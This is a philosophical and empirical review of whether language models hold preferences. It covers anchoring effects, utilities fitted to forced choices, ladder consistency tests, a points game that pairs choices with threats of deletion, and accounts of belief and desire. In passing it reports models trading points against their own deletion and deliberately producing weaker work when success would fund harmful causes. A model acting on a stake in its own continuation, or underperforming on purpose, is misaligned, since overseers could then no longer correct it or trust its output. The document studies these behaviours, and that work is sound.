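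Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) varies the wording and layout of questions in ways that clearly convey nothing about the goods. The revised version tests four open-weight models on choices such as a five-hour flight for $200 or a two-hour flight for $350. The probability that one model, Gemma 4 12B, would choose the cheaper flight fell from 92 to 59 percent when five blank lines were inserted after the question. Across three kinds of product, changes in wording and layout could affect choices as much as a change in price.

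The water-quality votes all came from one wording of the referendum, so Sonnet 5 might give quite different values if the researchers rephrased it. The high estimates might reflect a general tendency of the model or only its response to this wording.

### Orderly answers and arbitrary levels

The answers from Sonnet 5 and Terra are high and mostly orderly, much like the bids of the MBA students who bid high on wine and keyboards. We know that the students' level was partly arbitrary only because other students, with other digits, bid less for the same goods. We have no such comparison for the models. The taxes in the prompts were relevant numbers, because they were the cost of the policy, which a good adviser has to consider.

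A high valuation is not necessarily arbitrary. A model's recommendation to pay $1,155 might reflect the benefit to other households, or an assumption that a family earning $75,000 can spare 1.5 percent of its income. Either would be a reason for the figure, even if one could disagree with it. The human averages are not a reliable standard either. If people's use of dollars is partly arbitrary, as the experiments with jurors suggest, the gap between their answers and the models' might reveal as much about the people as about the models. Repeating the survey with random numbers in the prompt, as in the test outlined earlier, would better show whether the models' valuations are arbitrary.

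Even then, the level might not reflect the model's own valuation, because the models in both studies were choosing for someone else, and an adviser can recommend a policy or a room without valuing it. Gemini's hotel choices depended heavily on the client. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying for everything, the estimate for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, which means the model almost ignored the price. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Both changes in level follow from relevant information about who is paying.

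Removing the client from the prompt may not solve the problem. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers see this as a way to study human preferences using a model trained on human writing, so even a first-person answer may mainly reflect what people want.

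## Utilities fitted to language models' forced choices

The life-story experiment with GPT-5.4 used a now-common method in which researchers show a model two options, make it pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. From enough choices, they can calculate a utility for each option, a number that represents how strongly the model favors it. In the human experiments, the order of the goods was mostly consistent, but the level of the prices was in doubt. With language models, researchers disagree about whether the choices form a consistent order at all.

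### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

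Their formula allows for a model that doesn't always give the same answer. The utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a spread σ(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

The function Φ turns a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible.

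A simpler version sets every spread to 1, so the denominator is always √2. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies this version to 500 concepts. Suppose a model picks $5,000 over a coffee mug in 16 of 20 trials, and the discovery of a new particle over $5,000 in 13 of 20. If the mug has a utility of 0, the money must have a utility of 1.19 and the discovery 1.73. The zero and unit are conventional, as on any utility scale.

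| Comparison | Choices (invented) | Gap in utility | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 over the mug | 16 of 20 | 1.19 | 80% |
| Particle over $5,000 | 13 of 20 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Particle over the mug | not yet asked | 1.73 | 89% |

The last row is a prediction that the model's choices could contradict. If the model picks the particle over the mug about 18 times in 20, one set of utilities fits all three comparisons. If it picks the mug 14 times in 20, its choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can predict the more frequent choice in every pair.

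Mazeika and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a larger scale by predicting choices between pairs of outcomes they had left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0 percent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for models with better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

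The models answered each question separately, so they could not have achieved this by matching earlier answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and that these systems become more coherent with scale. The result was surprising in 2025, and the fit has held up well. Later disputes are mostly about how much order the fit establishes.

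### Exchange rates between outcomes

Fitted utilities have no level in the sense that wine prices do, but something like a level returns when outcomes come in quantities. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. These curves imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

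Small changes in a model's choices can greatly change these exchange rates. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by d. Equal utility then requires e^(d/a) times as many lives from the less favored country. If a is 0.5 and every spread is 1, a d of 0.8 gives an exchange rate of 5 to 1, and the model picks the favored country 71 percent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A d of 1.15 raises that share to 79 percent and the exchange rate to 10 to 1. An irrelevant number or a change of wording could therefore double a rate without changing the ranking of countries, which would closely resemble coherent arbitrariness. The headline figure of ten to one is hard to rely on until someone has tested for this.

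### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's choices stay orderly when an outcome improves by degrees. They took outcomes from the 2025 experiments and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions that varied a single property. One example in the paper's slides starts from "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and its highest is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. Human validators flagged 35 of the 146 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and 100 ladders remained.

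Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death, in 20 trials per pair. The seven win rates of a ladder against one statement make a curve, so each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the property strengthens:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A model that picks mild happiness over saving the alligator should also pick intense happiness over saving it. Like the scope tests in the water-quality survey, this check doesn't require knowing what happiness or an alligator is worth.

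Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of curves passed. Yet the models could order the steps. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. One of the failing curves comes from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which picked happiness over the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. Step 4 says only that the person is happy, without saying how happy, which may explain the first drop, but the second is harder to explain.

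The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
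| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, and Nano with reasoning beat the full-size model without it. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning. Size did not help consistently either. Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0 percent of its curves without reasoning. These results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, although companies often train small models on the answers of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

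A completely flat curve also passes. If a model picks the alligator over every degree of happiness, happiness has a win rate of zero at all seven steps, so the curve never falls. The model's preference may be perfectly consistent, but such a curve could not have failed. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1 percent of curves passed but only 58.0 percent had a significant trend, so at least 22 percent passed without one. Significant trends became less common in all six models when reasoning was on. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves instead of better-ordered ones.

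Ajayi and colleagues also found that, with reasoning on, curves about life and species passed 89 percent of the time, while curves about personal freedom passed 39 percent of the time. Religion was the other weak category. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkwardly written steps could account for much of the gap.

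### A good fit and a failed curve

Utilities predict 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices, yet other models fail two curves in five. Arithmetic explains part of the difference. A curve has six steps up, and one fall is enough to fail it. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would require each step to rise or stay level about 92 percent of the time (0.92⁶ is about 0.6). The two experiments measure different things, but a model could easily get about nine choices in ten right and still fail a test that requires six right in a row.

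The score also depends on which outcomes are compared. Most random pairs from a list of 500 varied outcomes are far apart in value, like a mug and a major discovery in physics. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into six equal groups, from worst to best, and chooses at random within a group. Five-sixths of random pairs come from different groups, so fitted utilities could predict all of those choices and half of the rest, or about 92 percent. A model can therefore score high with a rather coarse ranking. The steps of a ladder are close together, so a comparison with the alligator has to reflect small differences between them.

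A fixed list also gives the fit more freedom, because the computer can assign "A human is happy for ten minutes" whatever utility best matches the choices, and nothing else indicates what that number should be. A ladder adds an order that the researchers specified in advance. To confirm that this order affects the models' choices, Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices from each step's position. Their predictions were much more accurate than predictions from shuffled steps, and 95.1 percent of ladders passed this weaker test. So the models respond to the strengthened property, but not reliably at every step.

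The ladder test is very sensitive to small falls, which can occur by chance. Suppose a model's true probability of picking the ladder outcome rises evenly from 20 percent at the bottom to 80 percent at the top. With 20 independent trials per step, chance alone would produce at least one fall in over 70 percent of curves. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, to zero. Repeated trials then mostly give the same answer, so many of the falls probably have another cause, such as the wording of a particular step.

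Strictness probably matters most for GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Only 10.1 percent of its curves passed, even though a curve that moves in only one direction fits its win rates almost perfectly (R² = 0.964). Ajayi and colleagues calculated this model's win rates from its probabilities instead of counting answers, so exact ties are unlikely, and a fall of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to fail a curve. The slides present the low score as strong support for the view that such models contain many possible personas, but the scoring method could explain much of the low score.

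A curve can also fail without a cycle. If ordinary happiness beats the alligator in 90 percent of trials and intense happiness beats it in 80 percent, the curve fails, but a single ranking still describes what the model usually chooses. A cycle requires the win rate to fall from above 50 percent to below it. The pass rates don't separate these cases, but Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 100 percent, so many of the falls were probably large enough to produce cycles.

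They conclude that claims about emergent values deserve skepticism until models pass nearly every curve. This standard seems too demanding, since few people would meet it over 3,000 curves. But their results show that a good fit on fixed outcomes overstates how orderly the choices are. The NeurIPS version of the 2025 paper does not address the ladder test, which came out later.

### Threats in a points game

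Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had reached an even more negative conclusion using a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a possible deterrent, such as deletion or reduced computing power, at a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each severity from eight models, giving 48 combinations of model and version.

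They found meaningful preference coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations, where the model's choices changed substantially as the severity rose, either gradually or in one clean switch. Two of the five involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one each. Another 17 combinations showed what the researchers call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

These numbers depend heavily on the classification. At least 9 of the 17 "weak" combinations had large effects and missed a higher category only because the change was irregular. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from always taking three points to never taking them, depending on how severe the capability restrictions were. A model that always takes the points is classified as having no trade-off, although its behavior is completely consistent and the prompt tells it that its goal is to maximize points. Such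 a flat response would pass the ladder test but counts against coherence in the game, so the 5 in 48 and the 59.5 percent aren't directly comparable.

The answer format can also change the results. In a comparison from March 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks, including writing a poem, planning an attack on nuclear plants and doing nothing. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. With doing nothing set at zero, each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but its size often differed. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two bad tasks, which left those ratings uncertain, but for some tasks the difference between formats was too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

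The same comparison also included pairs of tasks, but only in the fixed format. A pair's rating tended to follow the sum of its two tasks' ratings, as one would expect from consistent preferences. Haiku was an exception in that it rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a person who likes two tasks may find both together too much work.

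### One ranking or several

Fitting a single set of utilities treats every inconsistency as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven publicly downloadable models. They used a stricter form of transitivity, under which a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. Violations were more common than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item would allow, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

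The formula in the 2025 paper gives each outcome its own spread, so it can fit some of these violations, but not a true cycle. Chawla and colleagues found cycles too. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses one of these three, with equal chances:

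| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in rankings 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. Each of these preferences holds two-thirds of the time, so the totals form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. Mixtures of rankings like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

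Chawla and colleagues see this as a sign that models hold plural preferences, inherited from the many people who wrote their training text. That may be right for the car dilemmas, but their method also found several rankings in answers about which US city has more people. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings for city populations and about two and a half for the dilemmas. Population is a matter of fact, so the extra rankings may sometimes reflect patterns of error rather than plural preferences.

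A prompt can be written to change the ranking. For *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave one model several personas, such as a slacker and a mathematician, and fitted separate utilities for each over 6,000 tasks. Correlations between the personas' utilities, including those of the default assistant, were no stronger than 0.51. Each persona may be fairly consistent, but utilities fitted under one prompt may not describe the model under another.

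### Newer models and real tasks

The claim that coherence grows with capability has some independent support. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work, including the 2025 utilities and the points game, for relying on stated preferences. They instead had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (a correlation of −0.67).

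Position bias, a tendency to pick the first option or the second regardless of content, accounts for part of this trend. After Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, hardly any trend remained after the same step. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict choices, but a model that always picks the first option may have no preference between the tasks rather than contradictory preferences.

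*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similarly high transitivity in choices between investment portfolios, from 0.957 to 1.000 on a scale where 1 means no cycles. The models did worst on the requirement that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Utilities fitted to pairs could therefore mispredict what a model will choose from a longer list.

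Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, slightly better than for GPT-4o in 2025. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing the prize.

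Work for a high-utility outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent), so that prize made no detectable difference. The judges could recognize better work, because adding a direct appeal for effort produced the winning work 76.8 percent of the time. The prize did affect the models' work when success would fund something plainly harmful. That work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no prize.

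The harmful causes gave a much starker contrast than the ranked outcomes did. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the high-utility and low-utility prizes both saved lives and differed only in the country, religion or animal species of those saved. A person who would rather save one group than another might still write an equally good essay for either.

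## Whether orderly structure is enough to attribute an attitude

On some philosophical views, a consistent ranking like those in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is a preference, even if it never makes a model work harder. On others, a preference must also affect what an agent does. The same disagreement arises about people whose prices depend on an irrelevant number.

The first test case is a student from the 2003 classroom whose Social Security number ends in 85. She bids $56 for the keyboard and $26 for the trackball, but with a low number she would have bid about $16 and $9. These figures are averages for the highest and lowest fifths of the class, so they are only a guess about any one person. The second test case is a hypothetical language model that, in separate conversations, prices an ordinary kettle at $15, a better kettle at $21 and a backpack at $30. After an irrelevant change to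 its prompt, it prices them at $45, $63 and $90.

The student might prefer the keyboard to the trackball, value the keyboard at $56, and believe that it comes with a mouse. Each attribution needs its own support.

### Consistent choice as preference

Ordinal utility theory represents an agent's choices by a ranking and assumes nothing about how strongly the agent wants anything. Combined with the view that preferences just are patterns of choice, it gives a short argument for crediting both agents:

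1. To prefer A to B is to choose A over B, or be disposed to, as part of a consistent pattern.
2. The student consistently puts the keyboard above the trackball, and the model consistently puts the better kettle above the ordinary one.
3. So the student prefers the keyboard, and the model prefers the better kettle.

But a price also ranks a good against money. A bid of $56 means that the student would rather have the keyboard than keep $50. With a low number, she would rather keep the $50. Changing the digits therefore changes her ranking of goods and money together, even though her ranking of the goods alone stays the same. A defender of the argument can reply that she has one complete set of preferences with a high number and another with a low number. This is consistent with the first premise, but it means that her preferences change with the digits.

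Interpretationism requires more than a consistent ranking. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett the view that having beliefs and desires is a matter of behaving in ways that others can interpret as rational given those attitudes. Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if this kind of interpretation predicts its behavior well. David Lewis defended a related view. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models, stating that a system has the attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well.

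On this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. The student's bid is evidence that she wants the keyboard only if she believes that bidding can get it for her. If she thought the box held a second trackball, the same bid would be evidence of a different desire. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) with a passage from Robert Stalnaker. He defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and he defines belief in a corresponding way.

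The student easily passes this test, since her bid, her payment and her later use of the keyboard would all make sense together. But the test doesn't clearly support the claim that she values the keyboard at $56, which predicts her actual bid but not what she would have bid with other digits. An interpretationist should instead say that she wants the keyboard, has a vague idea of its worth, and lets irrelevant numbers influence her bid, because this interpretation predicts both bids.

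The model is a harder case because a slight rewording can change what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of their two suggested replies is that each conversation produces a different agent, so a model writing poetry on Monday and playing chess on Tuesday is two agents with different goals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes "quasi-agents" whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to a conversation thread and not to the underlying model. On this view, one agent would value the ordinary kettle at $15 and another at $45, and neither would be inconsistent.

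This reply preserves a single level but gives up the orderly structure. The invented model gave each price in a separate conversation, so an agent that exists for only one conversation names one price and never ranks anything. The ranking appears only when a researcher compares the conversations, and she is then describing the model, whose price level triples. A defender could say that each short-lived agent would have priced all three goods in order. To check that, a researcher would have to ask for several prices in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them.

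The other reply is that the changing answers serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Perhaps the altered prompt suggests that the user expects high prices. In that case the prices would reflect a belief about what users expect and a desire to please them, and the model might have no preference between the kettles.

On many philosophical accounts, beliefs and desires require some minimum of coherence. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text may keep them below that minimum. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But a model that always gives its most probable answer will deny A, deny B, and affirm that one of them is true. Goldstein uses a related argument to conclude that a model's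 choices between actions will form cycles.

Yet a person would answer in the same way about a race in which two horses each have a 40 percent chance of winning. She would say that the first horse probably won't win, that the second probably won't either, and that one of them probably will. Nobody would infer that she has no beliefs about the race. An agent can fall short of ideal rationality and still have attitudes, and Goldstein doesn't establish how rational an agent must be to have them. He also notes that models may avoid the problem within a single conversation, which brings back the question of which agent has the attitudes.

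### Order from random shoppers

Becker's random shoppers are the standard example of order without preference. Suppose a shopper has m dollars for two goods, one of which costs p dollars a unit. She spends a random share α of her money on that good, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the rest on the other good. The number of units she buys is

x = αm/p

The average share is one half, so a large group of such shoppers buys an average of

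m/(2p)

units each. With $60 apiece, their purchases look like this:

| Price per unit | Possible purchases | Average purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0 to 12 | 6 |
| $10 | 0 to 6 | 3 |
| $20 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 |

Doubling the price halves the average purchase, even though no shopper has preferences. Peck (2006) notes that a single shopper maximizing a standard utility function would buy exactly these average amounts. If average spending is split equally between the two goods, the function is U = √(xy), where x and y are the amounts of each good. An economist who saw only the averages could fit this function perfectly and conclude that the shoppers like the two goods equally.

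The order comes from the budget. When the price doubles, the most that anyone can buy falls by half, and the average falls with it. This happens even if shoppers don't spend all their money. *Gary Becker's emergent rational agents* (2015) quotes a passage in which Becker lets impulsive households pick any affordable bundle with equal probability. The average purchase is then m/(3p), where m is the budget and p is the price, so it still falls as the price rises. Peck (2004) explains that Becker also considered households that try to repeat what they did before.

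This objection is decisive against inferring individual preferences from orderly averages, but much weaker against inferring them from one person's orderly choices. A single random shopper will buy more at $20 than at $10 a quarter of the time, and random bidders would put the keyboard above the trackball only half the time, whereas more than 95 percent of the students did so. Randomness therefore can't explain the students' ranking. But something other than preference could still produce the order, as the budget does for Becker's shoppers. A model might recall the usual retail price of each kettle and multiply it by a factor that depends on the prompt. It would then price the kettles in the same order in every conversation without preferring either.

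Researchers have used random choice as a rival hypothesis in at least six experiments on consumer demand, according to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*. Whether a consistency test can distinguish rational choice from random choice depends on how often random choices would pass it. Economists commonly use a rule called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, someone who picks bundle A when she could have afforded B should not pick B on another occasion when A would have cost less. Suppose a shopper spends $6 on apples and pears on each of two days. Apples cost $1 and pears $2 on the first day, and the prices are swapped on the second. If she divides her money at random, she breaks the rule only when she spends less than a third of it on apples on the first day and more than two-thirds on the second. She therefore passes eight times in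 nine. Detecting random choice reliably would take many more budgets, preferably with more goods.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of compliance with this rule. The experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews proposes richer tests, which researchers could run cheaply on models. He also advises keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The higher kettle prices, for example, would not be a mistake if the change to the prompt turned a student into a hotel manager.

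### The same choices from different attitudes

Even a perfect score leaves much undecided. Andrews relies on representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain rules of consistency if and only if some well-defined objective fits them. A model that passes such a test may still be pursuing a terrible objective, and several utility functions will usually fit the same choices. Andrews makes this point about evaluating and training AI systems, but one can extend it to attitudes:

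1. Passing a consistency test shows that at least one combination of beliefs and desires fits the agent's choices.
2. Other combinations fit the same choices equally well.
3. So passing the test doesn't establish which beliefs and desires the agent has.

The bets below illustrate the second premise. An agent chooses between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry. Each number in the last two columns is the chance of winning multiplied by what the money would be worth to the agent.

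| Explanation | Chance of rain | Worth of $10 if it rains | Worth of $10 if dry | Bet on rain | Bet on dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Needs money more in the rain | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Two agents can both bet on rain even if only one of them believes that rain is likely. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a more radical version of this point in 2000. Suppose an agent's confidence runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, so that b = 9p + 1, where p is an ordinary probability. If the agent subtracts 1 from b before weighing the value of each outcome, it will make the same choices as someone who uses p. In 2011 Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg drew on such cases to argue that we cannot infer what a person believes from representation theorems without further assumptions.

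The argument works better against beliefs than against preferences. Both agents in the table prefer the bet on rain, and every function that fits the student's choices ranks the keyboard above the trackball. But this doesn't settle why she ranks them that way or how much the difference matters to her. Ajayi and colleagues remark that philosophers often call utility representations easy to construct, and their ladder test makes a fit harder to get by fixing part of the order in advance. But a model could pass every ladder by using information about which outcomes people consider better.

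The main difficulty with the model's kettle prices is that they could express either a belief about the market, if the model was estimating what the kettles sell for, or a preference, if it was saying what it would give up for them. Both hypotheses predict the same order, so collecting more prices in the same format will not show which is right.

Ariely and colleagues argue that consistent choices do not establish a preference in humans either. They accept that ordinal utility may correctly represent people's choices under certain narrow conditions, but deny that it then reveals preferences "in any nonvacuous sense". They also ask how a price that tracks someone's Social Security number could reveal a true preference.

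The word "true" matters here because Ariely and colleagues are attacking the assumption in welfare economics that a person who chooses A over B will be better off with A. The student's bid is poor evidence that she would be better off with the keyboard than with $50. But she may still have a preference, because people can prefer things that do them no good.

The argument also doesn't extend easily from the price to the ranking. The precedent account explains a buyer's prices by assuming her ranking of the wines, so it can't also show that the ranking is an illusion. But it leaves open whether she prefers the rare wine or only believes that experts do.

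### A ranking without a price

A natural compromise is to attribute only the attitudes that stay the same when irrelevant things change. On this view, the student prefers the keyboard to the trackball but doesn't value it at an exact sum. Like the wine buyer, she has a range, from about $16 to $56, and no settled preference between the keyboard and any sum within it.

Such a gap is different from indifference. If the student were indifferent between the keyboard and $30, one more dollar should make her take the money. With a gap, she may be just as unsure at $31, or at $35.

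A gap can still cost her money. If she buys the keyboard for $50 after considering a high number and sells it for $20 after considering a low one, she has lost $30 in two trades that were both within her range. The problem would be worse if a company let the model buy and sell kettles, because anyone who could alter its prompt might sell it the ordinary kettle for $45, buy it back for $15, and repeat. The model would price the better kettle above the ordinary one throughout, so a stable ranking of goods does not protect against exploitation through the price level.

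The range may be as arbitrary as the price. Each student saw only one number, so no individual student's range can be determined from the classroom data, and the ends of that range might also shift with the wording of the question. An approximate range still describes the student more accurately than a precise $56. A researcher could measure a model's range directly by repeating the question with many different numbers.

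The compromise applies to the model only if it has preferences about kettles, in which case it prefers some kettles to others but doesn't value them in dollars. If it was estimating retail prices instead, the range from $15 to $45 reflects its uncertainty about the market, and the stable order reflects a belief that better kettles cost more.

### Preferences that begin with a choice

Another view is that the student has a preference if her bid leads her to go on valuing the keyboard at around $56 and she acts accordingly, even though her digits started it. Many preferences begin by accident, such as a taste for whatever food one's parents happened to cook. This view fits research, including work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, on "constructed" preferences, which people form while deciding.

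The evidence that choices can create preferences is fairly strong. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, some citing earrings that only the rejected face wore. When people later chose between the same pairs, they repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time if the faces had not been switched, but only 56 percent if they had.

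The switch matters because it avoids a statistical flaw in an older method, in which people rated some objects, chose between two with similar ratings, and then rated everything again. They usually rated the chosen object higher the second time. But researchers often discarded people whose choice contradicted their first ratings. This removed people who only weakly liked the object they chose, which could produce the apparent increase. With the card trick, people came to favor a face they had turned down, and they also rated it more highly when it appeared alone.

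The researchers found a similar effect on political opinions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a 12-item survey, then asked them to defend the altered positions. Participants noticed only about a fifth of the changes. By the end of the session, 10 percent had switched their voting intention from one political bloc to the other, and a further 22 percent had gone from firm support to undecided. The experiment did not measure how people actually voted.

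Whether such preferences last is less certain. Johansson and colleagues quote the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's conclusion that preferences produced by framing and context "often leave no trace". They also describe research in which people consistently paid more to avoid a worse pain, but how much they would pay to avoid any given pain varied greatly with the other pains on offer and the cash they had in hand. In Yoon and Fong's follow-ups, about half of the effect of a random price remained after several weeks. If the student is typical, she will keep part of her inflated valuation. On this view, she comes to value the keyboard more than she otherwise would have, though probably at less than $56.

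The invented model has no comparable way to keep a valuation from one conversation to the next. Within one conversation, it might stick to an earlier price, which could guide what it does afterward. A system that saves notes between conversations could keep the price for later ones.

People in the card trick adjusted their later choices to fit a false record of what they had chosen. If a model followed a price that a researcher had inserted into the conversation, that alone would not set it apart from them. This makes it less clear that the model is only reading back a record while a person has really formed a preference. The two differ in how long the effect lasts and how much else it influences.

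### Persistence, action and reasons

These considerations favor a more demanding view, on which order is evidence of an attitude only in combination with other things. Such a view could start from Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means having most of the dispositions people associate with that belief, including dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Someone who has only some of them is an in-between case, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it. A parallel account of preference would make a consistent ranking one disposition among many.

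The student has many of the others. She will pay with her own money, be pleased if she wins the keyboard, and presumably use it. She would also lower her bid if she learned that half the keys were broken. Her valuation of $56 fits the pattern less well, because it changes with something she would regard as irrelevant. The students denied that their digits had influenced them, so they would be unlikely to give the digits as a reason for their bids.

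For the model, most of the profile is missing or unknown. *AI Wellbeing* describes a system with more of it, a software agent built on a language model and initially given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such agents consult their goals when deciding what to attend to. Coding agents show even more of the profile. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how they break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans after failures. Beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job naturally explain this behavior. A ranking of kettles that never affects what a system buys, recommends or works toward has no such support from behavior.

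Goldstein and Levinstein are nonetheless cautious about agents, because users set the agents' goals, most agents start each session without memories, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of aims. The objection about goals seems the weakest, since employees also pursue goals that others set. The lack of memory is a more serious problem for attributing preferences, because we expect preferences to last more than a few hours.

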